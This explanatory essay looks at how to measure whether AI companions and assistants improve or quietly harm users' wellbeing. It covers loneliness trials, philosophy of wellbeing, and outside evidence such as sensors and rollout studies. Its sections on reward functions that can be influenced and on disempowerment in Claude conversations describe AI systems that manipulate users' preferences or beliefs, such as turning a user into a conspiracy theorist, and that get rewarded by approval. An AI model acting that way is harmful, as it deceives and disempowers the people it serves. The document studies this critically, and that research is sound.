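Most AI researchers who measure momentary feelings do so just before and after a conversation. The best-known example is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026). In one experiment, people who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes became less lonely by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, a similar amount to people who talked to another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and sitting alone doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each.

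A larger experiment suggests that a chatbot's manner affects how much it reduces loneliness. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion, by 2.1 points with a formal assistant built on the same model, and not at all with a bot that could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People who rate their loneliness before and after a chat can guess what the researchers hope to find. So in a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness only after the chat, and people who had used the companion were still less lonely than those who had used the limited bot (25.6 against 36.9).

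They also ran a week-long study in which one group chatted for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness fell after every daily session, by 5.9 points on average. This is good evidence of short-term relief that did not wear off after the first day.

The scores before each chat are better evidence of whether the benefits last. If relief carried over, people who used the chatbot should have arrived less lonely each day than people who had no chatbot. The reported estimates imply that loneliness before the chat fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 in the control group. Average levels were also similar, at 36.6 before chats and 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 in the control group on the three days for which the researchers give figures. So there is no sign that the benefit lasted until the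 next day, although a week may be too short for a lasting benefit to build up.

People in the control group had no chatbot, yet their loneliness fell over the week by more than the average drop after a chatbot session. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring. Familiarity with the questions could also have contributed. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited the AI with the whole decline among chatbot users.

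### How relief can accompany a loss

Suppose each chat lowers Ana's loneliness by 6 points for two hours. She is awake for 16 hours, so her average for the day falls by 6 × 2 ÷ 16 = 0.75 points. Suppose also that she gradually sees less of her friends, which raises her underlying loneliness by 0.02 points a day. Without the companion, she would have stayed at 40.

| Day | Before the chat | Just after the chat | Relief | Average over the waking day |
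|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 34.0 | 6 | 39.3 |
| 38 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 6 | 40.0 |
| 365 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 6 | 46.6 |

Every session helps Ana by the same amount all year. For the first five weeks she is slightly better off with the companion, and after that she is worse off by a growing margin. A one-week study would easily detect the 6 points of relief but could not detect a 0.14-point rise in the baseline.

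The numbers are invented, and if Ana kept seeing her friends, she would be 0.75 points less lonely all year, which is a real but small benefit. The spread of scores in the week-long study implies an SD of roughly 30 points, so 0.75 points is about 0.025 SD. The companion might also make no difference, even though Ana's relief is real, if she would otherwise have phoned her sister on a lonely evening and felt just as much better.

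UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues that measured both short-term and longer-term effects. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text another first-year student or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Students reported less negative mood after using the chatbot than after journaling, but on day 15 the chatbot group was no less lonely than the journaling group. Loneliness fell among students who had texted each other, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

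This is direct evidence that relief after a session need not reduce loneliness over time, but it does not show that the chatbot did harm. With about 100 students in each group, the trial, like the Replika trial, could have missed a small benefit. The comparison with human texting was also slightly uneven. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot*, reports that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started, and that most participants were not very lonely to begin with.

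Other studies find the same short-term lift. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier after five-minute chats with an AI than after journaling about the same topics. Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots improved mood slightly, but the effect shrank over a month. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, measured wellbeing with six general questions in two surveys about a year apart, which could detect a slow decline but not relief that lasted an evening.

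Some newer studies record feelings both in the moment and over longer periods. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) had 60 adults discuss a source of stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks. Participants rated their mood before and after each chat and completed a longer stress questionnaire after every fourth session. However, every participant had a chatbot, and the study did not randomise which version they used. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, collected frequent emoji mood reports during daily life and gave participants the PHQ-8 on days 0, 7 and 14. Because the emoji reports were not tied to the end of a chat, they can show how people feel during the rest of the day.

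Neither study lasts long enough to detect a slow loss like Ana's. Researchers could detect one without prompting people all year by running a week of random prompts every three months in two groups, one with the companion and one without. If Ana's standard stayed the same, her weekly averages would rise from about 39 to almost 47 over the year, even though she felt better after every chat.

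## The view that wellbeing includes losses people do not feel

Suppose Ana answered prompts about her mood at random times all year and was as cheerful in December as in January, with no change in how she graded her moods. During that time her friends stopped inviting her out, and she began letting her AI companion decide how to answer messages from her family. She didn't miss the invitations or mind the help. A perfect record of her feelings would show no loss, yet many philosophers think her life could have become worse for her. If they are right, the problem lies in how researchers define W, and more accurate memories or more consistent grading would not solve it.

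### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). One of these is hedonism, the view that people are better off the more pleasure and the less pain they have. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and Kahneman later proposed a similar method of adding up moments. A hedonist would say Ana has lost nothing unless she would have been happier without the companion.

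The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can reply that this attachment to reality is useful because people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it, and the dispute remains open.

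Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Someone who wants a friend wants more than the feeling of having one. On this view, if Ana still wants a friend she could call at midnight but no longer has one, she has lost something even if she hasn't noticed. But counting satisfied desires leads to odd results. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without improving it. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or count only what they would want if fully informed.

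Objective list theories name certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On most such lists, Ana is worse off in at least one respect. Critics find these theories elitist, and some philosophers have responded with a hybrid account, in which a good benefits people only if they enjoy or want it. Under that account, losing touch with her friends harms Ana only if she would have enjoyed or wanted their company.

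### The fox and the grapes

Desire theories have particular trouble with people who stop wanting what they cannot get. The social theorist Jon Elster explored this problem in *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so a theory that counts only satisfied wants implies that he loses nothing by going without. But the only reason he thinks they are sour is that he can't have them. Elster calls a preference formed in this way adaptive. He argues that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and we could not use the theory to choose between policies. Elster also thinks the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

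The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still rank high in happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen also writes in *The Standard of Living* (1987), "You could be happy, without having much freedom." He prefers to ask about people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

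Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes severely malnourished women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. Their village had no reliable clean water, but they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme to raise awareness, they washed more often, protected their food from flies and demanded clean water and a health visitor. They were pleased with the changes but much more discontented with the local government, so a satisfaction survey could have made the programme look like a failure.

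Nussbaum's alternative is a list of ten central capabilities. They include bodily health, practical reason (being able to plan one's own life) and affiliation (being able to live with and care for others). She lists what people should be able to do but leaves them free not to do it. If Ana chooses to stay home on Friday when she could see her friends, she still has the capability for affiliation, but she may have lost it if she is home because they have stopped inviting her. Robeyns points out that the approach can still miss a loss, because people sometimes ignore a real opportunity after coming to believe that it isn't meant for them.

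It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they could. But she also quotes David Clark, who judged that the evidence gives the idea only limited support. Most AI users are also in a very different position from the women Nussbaum met, because they have more options and many remember life without the product. The argument shows that people can be content despite a loss, but researchers still have to find out whether AI users have suffered one.

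### Overruling people about their own lives

If contentment is such weak evidence of wellbeing, researchers could declare almost any happy user worse off. Nussbaum takes this worry seriously and rejects two extremes. One is to treat all existing preferences as equally good guides to policy, which would mean that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until they asked for it. The other is to ignore what people want.

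Even researchers who avoid both extremes can misread people's lives. Robeyns passes on three warnings from the philosopher Serene Khader, which apply easily to Ana. A researcher might blame her psychology when her friends have moved away, overlook a trade-off such as giving up evenings out to finish a degree, or fail to recognise a good life unlike their own, perhaps one built around online friendships. It helps to ask people what they value before drawing up a list. David Clark surveyed ordinary South Africans about what makes a good life, and concluded that the capability approach should make more room for happiness and other mental states.

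Some philosophers reply that we should look at how a preference formed. The fox changes his mind through a process he is unaware of, whereas a Stoic deliberately learns to want less. If Ana thought it over and decided she preferred two close friends to ten acquaintances, her smaller circle need not be a loss. But people can't report a process they are unaware of, so it would be hard to tell these cases apart with a questionnaire.

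Khader thinks that an account of adaptive preferences also needs some idea of a good life. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for it, and probably would not have arisen in better ones. To apply this to Ana, a researcher would have to estimate what she would want if she had never had the companion.

Another reply is that researchers can ask people again once they know more or have tried the alternative. The women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to return to their old way of living, which is evidence that the programme helped them by their own standards. Researchers could show Ana how she spent the past year, or ask her to live without the companion for a while, and then ask which life she would choose.

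Researchers can also report each component of wellbeing separately and let readers choose how to weight them. Suppose an AI companion improves mood by 0.2 SD and reduces time with friends by 0.3 SD. An index that combines the two will show a benefit if mood gets more than 60% of the weight, and a harm if it gets less. A finding of harm also does not by itself justify interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can consistently hold a very demanding view of wellbeing and oppose all paternalism.

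### When the technology changes the standard

Asking people again is less helpful if the technology has changed what they value. In December Ana may sincerely prefer her new life, even though it would have appalled her in January. This is more than recalibration, because she now cares about different things.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined this kind of change in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In one of her examples, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one recommends it, but they are judging as vampires, and the person can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like or what they will come to care about. Paul suggests that the person ask instead whether they want to discover that new life. Someone who downloads a companion app faces a much less dramatic choice and may never notice making it.

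Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes taking a weighted average of what a person values at different times. Suppose Ana's January values give life with the companion a 5 and life without it a 7, while her December values give them 8 and 6. If the January values get a weight of w, the two lives score

With the companion: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

Without it: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

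The companion comes out ahead if w is less than a half. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w, and the ratings have to be on a common scale.

The choice is harder when the product has shaped the later values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that acts in steps and receives a reward for each action. The reward depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the AI's actions can change θ, the same action can earn a different reward later.

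In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. His ratings over three steps total +100, so a system built to maximise them will convert him. By his original standard, the three steps total −300.

Bob now approves of what the AI did, much as the women in Andhra Pradesh approved of the awareness programme. Approval in hindsight therefore isn't enough to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues found they could make the influence on Bob seem desirable by changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same.

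They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Six of them correspond to different answers about whose standard counts:

| Standard used | Why it is attractive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | The AI gains by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
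| The person's at the start | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing them | Old views get locked in |
| The one they would have developed without the AI | It allows for ordinary growth | The AI can't help them develop better values |
| One standard chosen as correct | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to choose |
| Every standard the person could come to hold | No version of the person loses out | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

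Using the starting standard can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep him writing poems anyway.

The last rule in the table requires that, for every θ,

expected reward with the AI ≥ expected reward without it

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no definitive answer. Researchers measuring wellbeing can still use the last rule as a check. Before users get the AI, researchers could ask them to describe a good life, and later ask them to judge their lives by both that description and the values they hold by then. If both judgements favour the AI, it matters less which standard counts. If they conflict, researchers can report both.

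### Turning the view into measures

To test for losses that people don't feel, researchers need a measure for each good. Several are particularly relevant to AI:

| Good | Possible measure | When a fall might not be a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time with others | Hours a week with friends and family in person | Ana sees fewer people but likes them more |
| Sleep | Hours slept and how regular they are | She had been oversleeping while ill |
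| Competence | How capable she feels in daily life | She has taken on harder tasks |
| Autonomy | Whether she makes her own important decisions and stands by them | She delegates only choices that don't matter to her |
| Independent skill | How well she writes a difficult letter with the AI turned off | She no longer needs the skill |

Sleep probably matters mainly because health and mood depend on it, while many philosophers count friendship and autonomy as parts of wellbeing in their own right. People's answers to questions about competence and autonomy also depend on their feelings more than it may seem. Ana may feel more capable because the AI handles everything difficult, so researchers should also test what she can do without it.

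Another difficulty, which Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*, is that wellbeing changes slowly, while developers optimise AI systems in fast cycles. A friendship might take two years to fade, and by then the company could have replaced the model several times. It is also hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular product feature.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

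In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for a loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

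Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. The person could be perfectly content in each case.

By this definition, losing a skill is disempowering if people need it to see the world accurately or to sense and act on what they value. But someone who can no longer navigate by the stars and has GPS is no worse off.

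Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They used Claude models to screen a week of conversations from December 2025 and rate the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

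Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential was rarer still for value judgements and actions. But at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

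Users often invited this influence. Some asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its judgment, while others asked it to write their romantic messages word for word and came back for more.

A few conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending a message the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

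The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where people seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

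This fits the idea that people can suffer a loss without feeling it, since nobody regrets a false belief while they still hold it. But the method partly explains the low ratings, because the researchers often identified distorted actions and judgements by looking for regret. Users also rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up might have been for a well-written letter. The researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

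High ratings could still influence future models, because developers use human feedback in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

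None of this shows whether anyone suffered lasting harm. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who let Claude script a break-up was lonelier or happier six months later. They probably missed some harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. They may also have counted some good advice as a risk, because the models that rated the conversations had only the user's account. If a partner really was abusive, for example, a blunt verdict could have helped the user see that.

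There was also no comparison with life without Claude. Someone who believed that strangers were following them might have found encouragement on an internet forum instead. To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow users and a comparison group for months, and track their friendships, decisions and skills as well as how they felt about each.

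## The view that reports need evidence from outside the user

Ana might care a lot about keeping her friends but not notice that she is losing them, or not connect the loss with her companion. Some researchers expect this to be common because they think people are bad at noticing causes that act slowly. So, whatever wellbeing consists of, they want to check wellbeing scores against evidence that doesn't come from the user.

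### A mistake about speed

A trial with programmers shows how wrong people can be about what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers recruited for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

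The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they were not bad at judging time in general. They reported the actual times themselves after each task, and Becker and colleagues could partly check these reports against screen recordings. The reports on single tasks were good enough to reveal that AI slowed the developers down, even though the developers thought overall that it had sped them up. To judge the AI's effect, they had to compare each task with a version of it that never happened. Ana faces the same problem when she judges her companion.

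Some developers may have made this mistake because they found the work less tiring with AI and took ease for speed, though the evidence for this is unclear. Spending an evening with an AI companion is also easier than arranging one with friends.

The comparison with wellbeing is limited because sixteen programmers are a small and unusual group, and because Ana knows her mood more directly than a developer knows how many minutes have passed. The trial therefore gives little reason to doubt that she feels as she says, though it does give reason to doubt her explanation of why.

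The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers used AI tools from the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part.

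METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them a newer or an older model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot can't show how either model compares with having none.

People's estimates have also grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check publicly available work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. People gave broadly consistent answers to the survey's different questions about value, but METR points out that consistent answers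 can still be wrong. A 20-item loneliness scale has the same weakness, since all 20 answers come from one person.

### What people choose

Companies have long used behaviour as their outside evidence, assuming that people who watch for longer like what they are watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this assumption can be wrong even when a company wants to make its users happy.

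Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may hope someone takes it away. The researchers model such a person as two selves, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead, and treat the wishes of the self that thinks ahead as what the person really wants. When a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically watches another. Otherwise, the self that thinks ahead decides whether to stop.

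Let q be the chance, after each video, that the considered self still wants more, and p the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. A video is worth v while the considered self is interested and nothing after that. The same time would be worth g if the user spent it on something else. On average,

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − g)/(1 − q) − g·p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part after the point when they would rather have stopped. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and g = 1.

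| Version of the app | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that counts only videos would rate the second and fourth versions equally, although one doubles the benefit and the other eliminates it. If p rises a little further, a visit does the user more harm than good, and the considered self stops opening the app. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse as people quit "cold turkey".

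Whether people come back is therefore more informative than how long they stay, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest offering breaks and seeing whether people leave as soon as they get one. Or a company could ask users how long they want to spend on the app. In the third row, users would say five videos and the company would record eight.

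These checks work only if users can foresee what a visit will do to them, as the model assumes. If Ana can't tell that she is losing friends because of her companion, she has no reason to quit. She could even become more loyal to it as her life gets worse. Suppose she uses the third version of the app and her friends drift away, so that an evening elsewhere is worth only half as much to her and g falls to 0.5. The net benefit of a session then rises from 2 to 6 because her alternatives are worse, even though the app is no better. Similarly, the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who gave unpaid time to say goodbye to a chatbot showed that they were attached to it, but not that they were better off.

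What people engage with on real platforms does differ from what they want on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked to maximise each person's engagement and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

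Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. But participants rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 SD higher than the latest tweets, and they rated the political ones 0.18 SD lower. The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier (by 0.27 SD) and slightly happier (by 0.12 SD), so engagement was a poor measure of what people wanted, though not the opposite of it.

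Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by people's stated wishes. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated wishes are also self-reports, and people gave them one tweet at a time, so they can't show which feed would leave someone better off after a year.

### What people write

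People may reveal things in conversation that they would not put in a questionnaire. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and MIT, searched for such signs by running 25 classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier prompts a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot calls them "honey". Five classifiers detect broad themes, including loneliness and dependence. The other 20 detect specific signs and run only on conversations where a related theme was found.

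A small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use, while a few showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could easily hide a large effect on these few people. Over the following weeks, the signs became rarer or stayed level for most heavy users and became more common for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives caused these changes.

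It is not clear how well these signs track wellbeing. The researchers tested the classifiers on a small set of example conversations, which shows at most that the classifiers can recognise a pet name or a request for comfort. They also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users, and found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of the signs. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who were lonelier at the start also showed more of them. But someone who starts telling a chatbot about their loneliness could be getting lonelier or finally dealing with it, and someone who stops writing leaves no text to classify.

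The same research shows how easily users' choices can be mistaken for effects of the AI. In ordinary use, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. People who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice.

Classifiers can drift too. In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a sign as present if any message in a conversation triggered it. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 63% of those with a hundred, so Ana would seem to become more emotional if her chats just got longer. The researchers tested a correction that estimates how often a fixed number of messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include a flagged one. The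 overall pattern stayed similar, though the heaviest users scored somewhat lower.

Some of the classifiers judge the chatbot's messages, so an update that makes it more affectionate would raise their counts even if users behaved as before. The results also depend on which language model does the classifying. If researchers replace that model halfway through a study, they change the reporting function, and similar messages could be classified differently before and after the switch.

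However, researchers can keep an old version of a classifier and use it to grade January's and December's conversations by the same standard, while Ana cannot reliably judge her own life by the same standard in both months. Researchers need to keep the conversations to do this, but Phang and colleagues stored only the classifiers' labels, to protect users' privacy.

### What phones and watches record

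Phones and watches can record movement, sleep, calls and screen time with no effort from the user. Researchers typically collect these data alongside mood ratings for several weeks, then train a statistical model to predict the ratings. In *MoodScope* (2013), Robert LiKamWa and colleagues predicted the daily moods of 32 people from their calls, messages and app use. Their accuracy was 66% at first and 93% after two months of training on each person's own data. In *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing* (2019), Afsaneh Doryab and colleagues could tell more lonely students from less lonely ones with about 80% accuracy.

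Figures like these can be misleading. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017), Orianna DeMasi, Konrad Kording and Benjamin Recht found that most studies did not check whether their models did better than guessing each person's usual mood. For some measures, that guess alone accounts for more than 80% of the variation. A model that predicted a 7 for Ana every day would match her scores all year but could never detect a change.

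Models also transfer badly to new people. In *GLOBEM* (2022), Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested published methods for detecting depression on groups of students the methods hadn't been trained on, and they generally did little better than chance. This is probably because the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. For example, a night at home may be rest for a nurse but a bad sign for a first-year student.

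The meaning of a behaviour can also change for one person, especially when the product under study changes that behaviour. If Ana used to spend hours on her phone only when she was unhappy, a model will learn to associate high screen time with unhappiness. Once she has an AI companion, she spends hours on her phone in good moods too, and the model will indicate a decline that may not have happened. A new watch that measures sleep differently could have a similar effect.

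Sensors are probably more useful for simple facts. A researcher doesn't need a model of Ana's mood to see that she went out on nine evenings in January and two in December.

### What friends and family notice

Ana's sister might notice that Ana has stopped mentioning her friends. In a meta-analysis, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack (2009) found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by someone who knew them. Friends and relatives evidently know something about a person's wellbeing, but they see only part of that person's life, and both ratings contain noise. The correlation also comes from comparing people with each other, so it does not show that a friend would notice one person's slow decline.

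A friend's or relative's standard can drift too. A sister who sees Ana every week may get used to her being quieter, just as Ana does. She may also rely on what Ana tells her, or dislike the idea of a chatbot companion and be too quick to see harm. The friends Ana no longer sees can't report much about her, so the people best able to rate her in December are the friends she has kept.

Ratings from strangers could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could record a short interview with each user every few months, then have people who have never met the users rate the recordings in random order, without knowing the dates. Each rater would then judge recordings from January and December by roughly the same standard. But they would still be judging how users come across in an interview, and users could hide a good deal.

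### What institutions record

Health and education records, such as prescriptions, hospital admissions, absences and grades, often date from before a product existed, and they cover people who would never answer a survey. But they miss most ordinary unhappiness. If Ana's wellbeing fell from 7 to 5, she would probably not see a doctor about it.

What records mean also changes over time. Antidepressant prescriptions rise when more people are depressed, but also when more people are willing to ask for help. A chatbot that persuades a depressed user to see a doctor would add to prescriptions while improving that person's life. Grades are an especially poor guide to the effects of AI, because students can use it to do their work.

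Institutions can also supply dates. For example, Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) combined the date Facebook reached each college with answers from a large health survey of American students.

"Social Media and Mental Health" compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. For example, if mental health worsened by 0.12 SD at a college that got Facebook and by 0.04 SD at one that didn't, Facebook would account for the 0.08 SD difference, assuming the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The actual estimate was about 0.085 SD. After Facebook arrived, students were also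 more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work.

The students did not have to notice that Facebook was affecting them, because the researchers inferred its effect from the rollout dates. But the students still reported their own mental health. If Facebook made them more willing to describe themselves as depressed, the estimate includes that change in reporting as well as any change in how they felt. The size of the effect also may not apply to modern video feeds or chatbots, which are very different from Facebook when it was a network of fellow students. Researchers could still use the same method when an AI company releases a product in some countries or schools before others.

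### Checking self-reports against self-reports

Researchers turned to outside evidence because they doubted self-reports, but they have mostly used self-reports to check it. Phang and colleagues compared their classifiers with a survey. Sensor studies train their models on mood ratings, and psychologists judge friends' ratings partly by how well they match the person's own. Even Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to find out when engagement is a good sign. If self-reports drift, any measure that always matches them must drift too.

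How serious this is depends on when the researchers do the matching. Suppose that in January Ana reports a 7 in weeks when she goes out two evenings and a 5 in weeks when she stays in. By December she always stays in and reports a 7. If the researchers retrain their model every month, it will link staying in with a 7, and the loss will no longer show in its predictions. If they keep the January model, it will predict a 5, which is what Ana would have answered by her old standard in the hidden-loss history.

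The two-point gap could reflect a loss, but it would also appear if Ana had come to enjoy quiet evenings as much as she once enjoyed going out. In that case, her 7 would be accurate and the January model would be out of date. Researchers can infer from the gap that the link between her behaviour and her score has changed, but they need other evidence, such as the blind interview ratings, to find out why.

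The objection doesn't apply to measures that aren't used as proxies for feelings. Becker and colleagues, for example, could tell whether developers took 119 minutes or 100 without asking how they felt. If friendship is part of wellbeing in its own right, as objective list theories hold, a record of time with friends is evidence about wellbeing even if it doesn't predict mood.

For everything else, the best available check is to compare sources that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Milli and colleagues had both readers and GPT-4, a language model, judge how angry and how partisan each tweet was. Readers could be misled by their own politics, while GPT-4 could not see pictures or follow links and had biases of its own. Both sets of judgements led to the same broad conclusions, which would be surprising if either kind of error were driving the results. Suppose each of two sources has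 a 10% chance of wrongly showing a decline. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 1%. If they always make the same errors, the second source adds no evidence because the chance is still 10%.

Many sources of information about Ana would share the same errors. Her score, her conversations with the companion and her sister's opinion all depend partly on what Ana believes about her own life. If she thinks she is fine, all three may suggest that she is, but her watch would still record that she was sleeping badly. Researchers would therefore learn more by combining her score with the watch data than with her sister's opinion, even if her sister's opinion matched the score more closely.

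Sources with quite separate errors can show that something in Ana's life has changed, but not that the companion caused the change. If her closest friend moved abroad in the spring, her score, her sleep and her sister's rating could all get worse even if the companion had no effect. The METR researchers could attribute the slowdown to AI because they randomly chose which tasks the developers would do with it.

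## Does random assignment cancel the drift?

A trial of an AI companion can randomize people, as the METR trial randomized tasks. If researchers give the companion to a random half of 1,000 volunteers, the two halves should start about equally happy and equally strict in how they grade their lives. Holidays, bad news and boredom with the survey should then affect both halves alike. The difference between their final scores would show the companion's effect even if everyone's standards had drifted, as long as the companion didn't change how its users grade their lives.

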